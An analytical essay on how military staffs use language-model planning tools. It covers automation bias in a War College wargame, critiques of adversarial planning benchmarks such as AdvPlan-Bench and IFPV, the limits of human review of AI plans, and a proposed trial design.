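The U.S. Army War College has watched staffs use language models in wargames. On 18 July 2025, a team on a course for staff officers played a wargame set in the Pacific with access to Donovan, which ran GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of what the organisers had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for solutions.

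Donovan produced a plan that looked valid but didn't account for limits on resources. About 30 minutes into the game, the players realised that it wouldn't work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the plan had anchored the team, meaning that the first answer it saw limited its later thinking. They say this delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

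The story is a believable example of automation bias, but Wilcox and Metcalf don't compare the team with one that planned without AI, and officers can also become attached to a colonel's first idea. The players found the flaw themselves, and ordinary software could have caught it by adding up the resources. The War College's earlier experiments with another Army headquarters had found that language models could not reliably calculate or reason about geography.

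People don't always follow an AI tool's first recommendation. In the exercise that omitted Taiwan, the students' final policy was much less aggressive than Donovan's initial one.

Newer models should make fewer arithmetic errors but may not be easier to supervise. War on the Rocks argues that as output becomes more coherent, persuasive reasoning can hide a weak assumption, and that reviewing a finished plan is a different task from building one. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staffs think about a problem before they consult a model, and that training show officers how models fail. Both suggestions seem sensible and would take few resources to test.

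### What are headquarters using now?

The U.S. military is already using such tools. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. It continuously searches intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people select the targets. In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, for document-heavy planning and logistics work. U.S. Forces Japan had already used language models in its everyday planning. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts built prototypes beside staff at U.S. Transportation Command during the Iran war.

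War on the Rocks expects such tools to allow smaller headquarters, which would be easier to hide and move. It recommends that commanders cut mainly the people who produce information and keep the experienced officers who can challenge it. It also warns that an enemy could use decoy formations and false signals to exploit a staff's deference to the software, without tampering with the software itself. A small staff that had cut too many analysts might then process the false information quickly without recognizing it as false.

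Daily use of Agent Network will produce evidence about its convenience and ordinary errors, but probably little about whether it can anticipate unexpected enemy moves. If it leaves out a move that the enemy never makes, nobody will have reason to notice the omission.

### Testing plans against a simulated enemy

Researchers have begun to build tests in which a second program answers the first program's plan. Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026), in *AdvPlan-Bench*, generated 150 invented scenarios from five templates, including intercepting ships and evacuating civilians. Blue has a fixed plan in each one, and Red replies with its own. The program scores every plan as follows:

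- quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk
- Blue's advantage = (Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) ÷ 4

An advantage of 0.5 means the two plans are equally good. When Red made one random reply, Blue's average advantage was 0.518. When Red generated eight replies and used the best, Blue's average advantage fell to 0.486 and its win rate in a simplified battle from 90 to 82 percent.

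Red chooses the reply with the highest quality score, which doesn't depend on Blue's plan, so these figures don't show how well a plan holds up as the enemy searches harder for an answer to it. Given the same eight replies, Red would choose the same one whether Blue was attacking or withdrawing. The best of eight random plans will on average score higher than a single one, so a fall in Blue's advantage was close to inevitable. Red's average quality rose from 0.163 to 0.288, and dividing that rise by four gives 0.031, which is almost the whole fall.

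Kapanova and colleagues also used several programs to try to improve Blue's plan. Five programs proposed versions with different emphases, simulated Reds responded to each version, and another program revised the two best. It chose the revisions from a fixed list, such as adding a backup means of communication if Red's strongest reply was a cyberattack. Blue then won 81 percent of battles, no more than its original plan had won against the best of eight replies.

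In the benchmark, a fixed program stands in for a language model and produces output in the same format. The three independent raters are also programs. Kapanova and colleagues state that the benchmark provides no evidence about real-world decisions.

They also report that a setting meant to frame a scenario in Blue's favour had no effect until they fixed the code, because the program stored the setting without using it. A headquarters could make the same mistake with an enemy option that appears on the planner's menu but never affects the simulated enemy's behaviour.

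*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, describes a smaller version called COA-Bench. Across 50 scenarios, Blue's win rate fell from 92 to 82 percent when Red chose from eight replies. COA-Bench uses the same scoring formula, so its similar result adds little independent support.

### An enemy that learns to predict bombers

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, simulate an enemy that does respond to what Blue is doing. Blue sends bombers and fighters across a two-dimensional map to destroy a command centre, and Red defends it with layers of air defences. On Blue's side, language models divide up the planning:

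1. One finds possible routes.
2. One estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and time.
3. One combines them into a timed plan for all the aircraft.
4. A rule-based checker looks for violations, such as using more missiles than an aircraft carries, and sends faulty plans back for repair.

The enemy uses a language model that Huang and colleagues trained on simulator records. It predicts where Blue's aircraft, especially the bombers, will go, and moves and fires its defences accordingly.

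Plans from the full system succeeded 86 percent of the time against a baseline enemy without a trained model, compared with 72 percent for plans that one language model wrote in a single step. In a separate test against the trained enemy, the full system's plans succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for plans from the best competing planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Huang and colleagues also let a general-purpose language model, GLM-5, control the enemy. The table shows how often attacks by some of the same planners succeeded against each enemy.

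| Planner and setting | Baseline enemy | GLM-5 as enemy | Trained enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, difficult | 55% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3, difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, easy | 7% | 67% | 4% |

In these tests, GLM-5 was a weaker enemy than the baseline. A staff that asked a general-purpose model to play the enemy might therefore become more confident in a plan that a simpler test would have shown to be fragile. Training doesn't guarantee a stronger enemy, either. When Huang and colleagues trained the enemy's model without extra emphasis on the bombers, one plan succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent against an untrained enemy, possibly because decoys misled the model.

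Huang and colleagues then compared how human experts, a simulation and a language model that read the plans ranked seven plans. The experts matched the simulation on five, differing only on the order of the top two, while the language model matched it on three. This is mild evidence that experienced people can judge such plans well, though the simulation is not a record of real battles. The ranking puts Plan 7 last because it failed under enemy fire, but another table gives a Plan 7 the highest success rate of seven plans against the trained enemy. If these are the same plan, the ranking is hard to trust.

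Blue must follow its plan exactly in these simulations, even when the enemy does something unexpected. This keeps the test focused on the plan, but the simulations can't show how well a planner recovers from a surprise.

### Can the simulated enemy do anything its designers did not list?

In AdvPlan-Bench and COA-Bench, Red builds its replies from types of action that the designers defined, so it can combine actions in new ways but cannot take a kind of action they left out.

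IFPV's enemy has more freedom, because it controls where its units go and when they fire. It might trap the bombers in a way no programmer had imagined. But the simulator represents only things like movement, weapon range, suppression and damage, so the enemy could not jam the bombers' navigation or bribe a mechanic. Huang and colleagues leave detecting deception to future work.

These tests are useful because they can find weaknesses in a plan that a staff might miss. But they cannot measure how an AI planner handles a move its designers did not anticipate, because those designers and the simulated enemy's designers work from the same set of possible actions.

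### Does a human supervisor supply the missing judgement?

Many plans for military AI rely on a person to review the machine's output. This review helps against an unanticipated move only if the reviewer notices something the machine left out and acts on it.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, doubt that human reviewers will reliably catch an AI's errors. They cite research in which people in high-stakes operations accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. They also cite a 2024 review which found that people working with AI can outperform people alone, but that the benefit declines when people stop checking the output. War on the Rocks cites three researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who found that human review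 gives little protection against error when the interface encourages deference.

The rates at which people accept a machine's advice in other settings may not apply to a headquarters, where officers sometimes have hours to examine a plan. They may also depend on how obvious the errors are and how reliable the machine has been. But even a rough rate shows why adding a supervisor can improve or worsen results, depending on the situation.

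Suppose a supervisor accepts 70 percent of a tool's bad plans, in the middle of the range that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat report, and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of its good ones. The staff replaces every rejected plan with its own, and 48 percent of the staff's plans are good, as in DASH-3. On prepared problems, 97 percent of the tool's plans are good. After an unanticipated enemy move, suppose only 20 percent are good, while the staff does as well as before. Only the 97 and 48 percent figures are real results, and the others are illustrative. The table shows the percentage of good plans in each case.

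| | Tool alone | People alone | Supervisor rejects 30% of bad plans | Supervisor rejects 80% of bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepared problem** | 97 | 48 | 95 | 96 |
| **Unanticipated move** | 20 | 48 | 31 | 50 |

In the second row, a deferential supervisor raises the share of good plans from 20 to 31 percent by replacing some bad plans, but people would have reached 48 percent by ignoring the tool. On the prepared problem, supervision slightly reduces the share of good plans, because the supervisor sometimes replaces a good machine plan with a worse human one.

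A staff would therefore want to defer to the tool on problems it was prepared for and distrust it after an unanticipated move, but it is hard to tell which situation applies. After months of good plans, a staff might trust its software as much as the Patriot crews trusted theirs. If a tool is right 97 percent of the time, an officer will see a bad plan only about once in 33 plans and get little practice at spotting one.

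DASH-3 may have encouraged participants to trust the system without testing that trust. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said that some machine plans were about 80 percent solutions and that this increased her trust in the system, which was a reasonable reaction to useful output. The organisers could have tested whether she and her colleagues would catch a dangerous error by inserting some faulty plans and counting how many they rejected. Neither account mentions such a check.

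Long-term reliance on AI planning tools could also weaken their users' judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that Clausewitz's *coup d'œil* develops through practice, so officers who let software do the planning may never acquire it. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that automation bias can make people less likely to use and maintain their expertise. This fits Kahneman and Klein's finding that skilled intuition needs long practice with clear feedback. But the concern depends on traditional staff work providing such practice, and much of that work consists of collecting data and preparing briefings. An officer who used the time saved to play more wargames might develop better judgement than before.

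### Would shared models narrow what staffs notice?

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry about what they call algorithmic monoculture. If many staffs use the same AI systems, they may lose the differences in thinking that help someone recognise novelty, deception or a surprise attack.

Hypothetically, suppose that each of ten headquarters has a 60 percent chance of overlooking a particular enemy move. If they plan independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. If they all consider only what one model suggests, that chance rises to 60 percent. The army as a whole is then much more likely to be surprised, even though each headquarters is no more likely to overlook the move than before.

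The same thing can happen within one headquarters. Suppose that officers miss half of the enemy's new moves and their software misses 60 percent. If their misses are independent, together they miss 30 percent. If the officers consider only the moves the software suggests, the team misses 60 percent, which is more than the officers would have missed alone.

Even without AI, real headquarters are less independent of each other than the first example assumes, because they share doctrine, schools and intelligence reports. Israel's analysts, for example, shared a mistaken assumption in 1973. The planners at U.S. Forces Japan traced their models' shared assumption to military doctrine. It is therefore more useful to compare what officers who share a model overlook with what officers who share an education already overlook, and either group could overlook more. A language model trained on other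 countries' military history might suggest something that no American staff college teaches.

More ideas also help only if somebody acts on them, which commanders failed to do at Pearl Harbor and on the Gaza border.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that military academies teach officers to challenge AI output, record the reasons for their decisions and keep methods that work without computers. An army could also have some staffs write their own list of enemy moves before they see the model's. Comparing the two lists would take perhaps an hour and would show whether the model was adding to the staff's ideas or replacing them.

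### A trial that would test the question

To compare how people and machines cope with unanticipated moves, researchers would need a human enemy who can try anything plausible, and staffs that are alike except for their use of software. A trial could work as follows:

1. Researchers recruit experienced planners and randomly assign them to staffs with or without planning software. In a third group, the software plans alone. Everyone gets the same briefing and the same time, and any hours that people spend preparing data for the software count towards its time.
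2. Before play begins, each staff hands in a sealed list of the enemy moves it has considered, with a probability for each, and of its own planning assumptions.
3. A human Red team studies the situation and may describe any action in plain words. Umpires decide whether the action is physically possible and what follows from it, without knowing which kind of staff Red is facing.
4. In half of the games, the organisers secretly change a rule, for example by making a marsh passable after a dry week. In the other half nothing changes, so a staff can't do well by raising the alarm all the time.
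5. The staffs may revise their plans whenever they like until the game ends.

The sealed lists would record what each staff had considered, which historians seldom know. The researchers should score anticipation, detection and recovery separately. They could count how many of Red's actual moves were on the list, how quickly each staff noticed that something was wrong, and how much of its usual success it kept after the surprise. If staffs without software listed more of Red's moves than the software did, this would support the claim that commanders can think of moves a model misses. If staffs with software noticed changes later than those without it, automation bias would be a likely reason. People might anticipate no better than software but recover faster, which a single overall score would hide.

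The organisers would have to let Red's successes stand, which the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 did not do. They should also run some games in which Red knows it faces software and has had time to study it, since a real enemy would probably try to study it too. Human planners should meet each surprise only once, because they will remember it, whereas technicians can reset the software.

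One game would prove very little. If one kind of staff succeeded in 40 percent of games with a surprise and another in 60 percent, researchers would need about 95 such games for each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the true rates were 45 and 55 percent, they would need about 390. Exercises the size of Millennium Challenge are too large to repeat that often, but hour-long problems like those of DASH-3 are not.

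The Air Force already has some of what it would need to test AI planning tools against unexpected enemy moves. Executive Gov reports that the Air Force's research laboratory has built software that lets competing companies' tools run in a single test environment. Organisers can announce a closed airfield by hand, and they could announce an enemy move the same way. A War on the Rocks article recommends that the Pentagon designate one headquarters as a testbed for smaller staffs that use AI, and that headquarters could host longer games. Researchers could test whether reliance on software erodes skill by bringing the headquarters' officers back after a year to plan against a new Red team with the software switched off.
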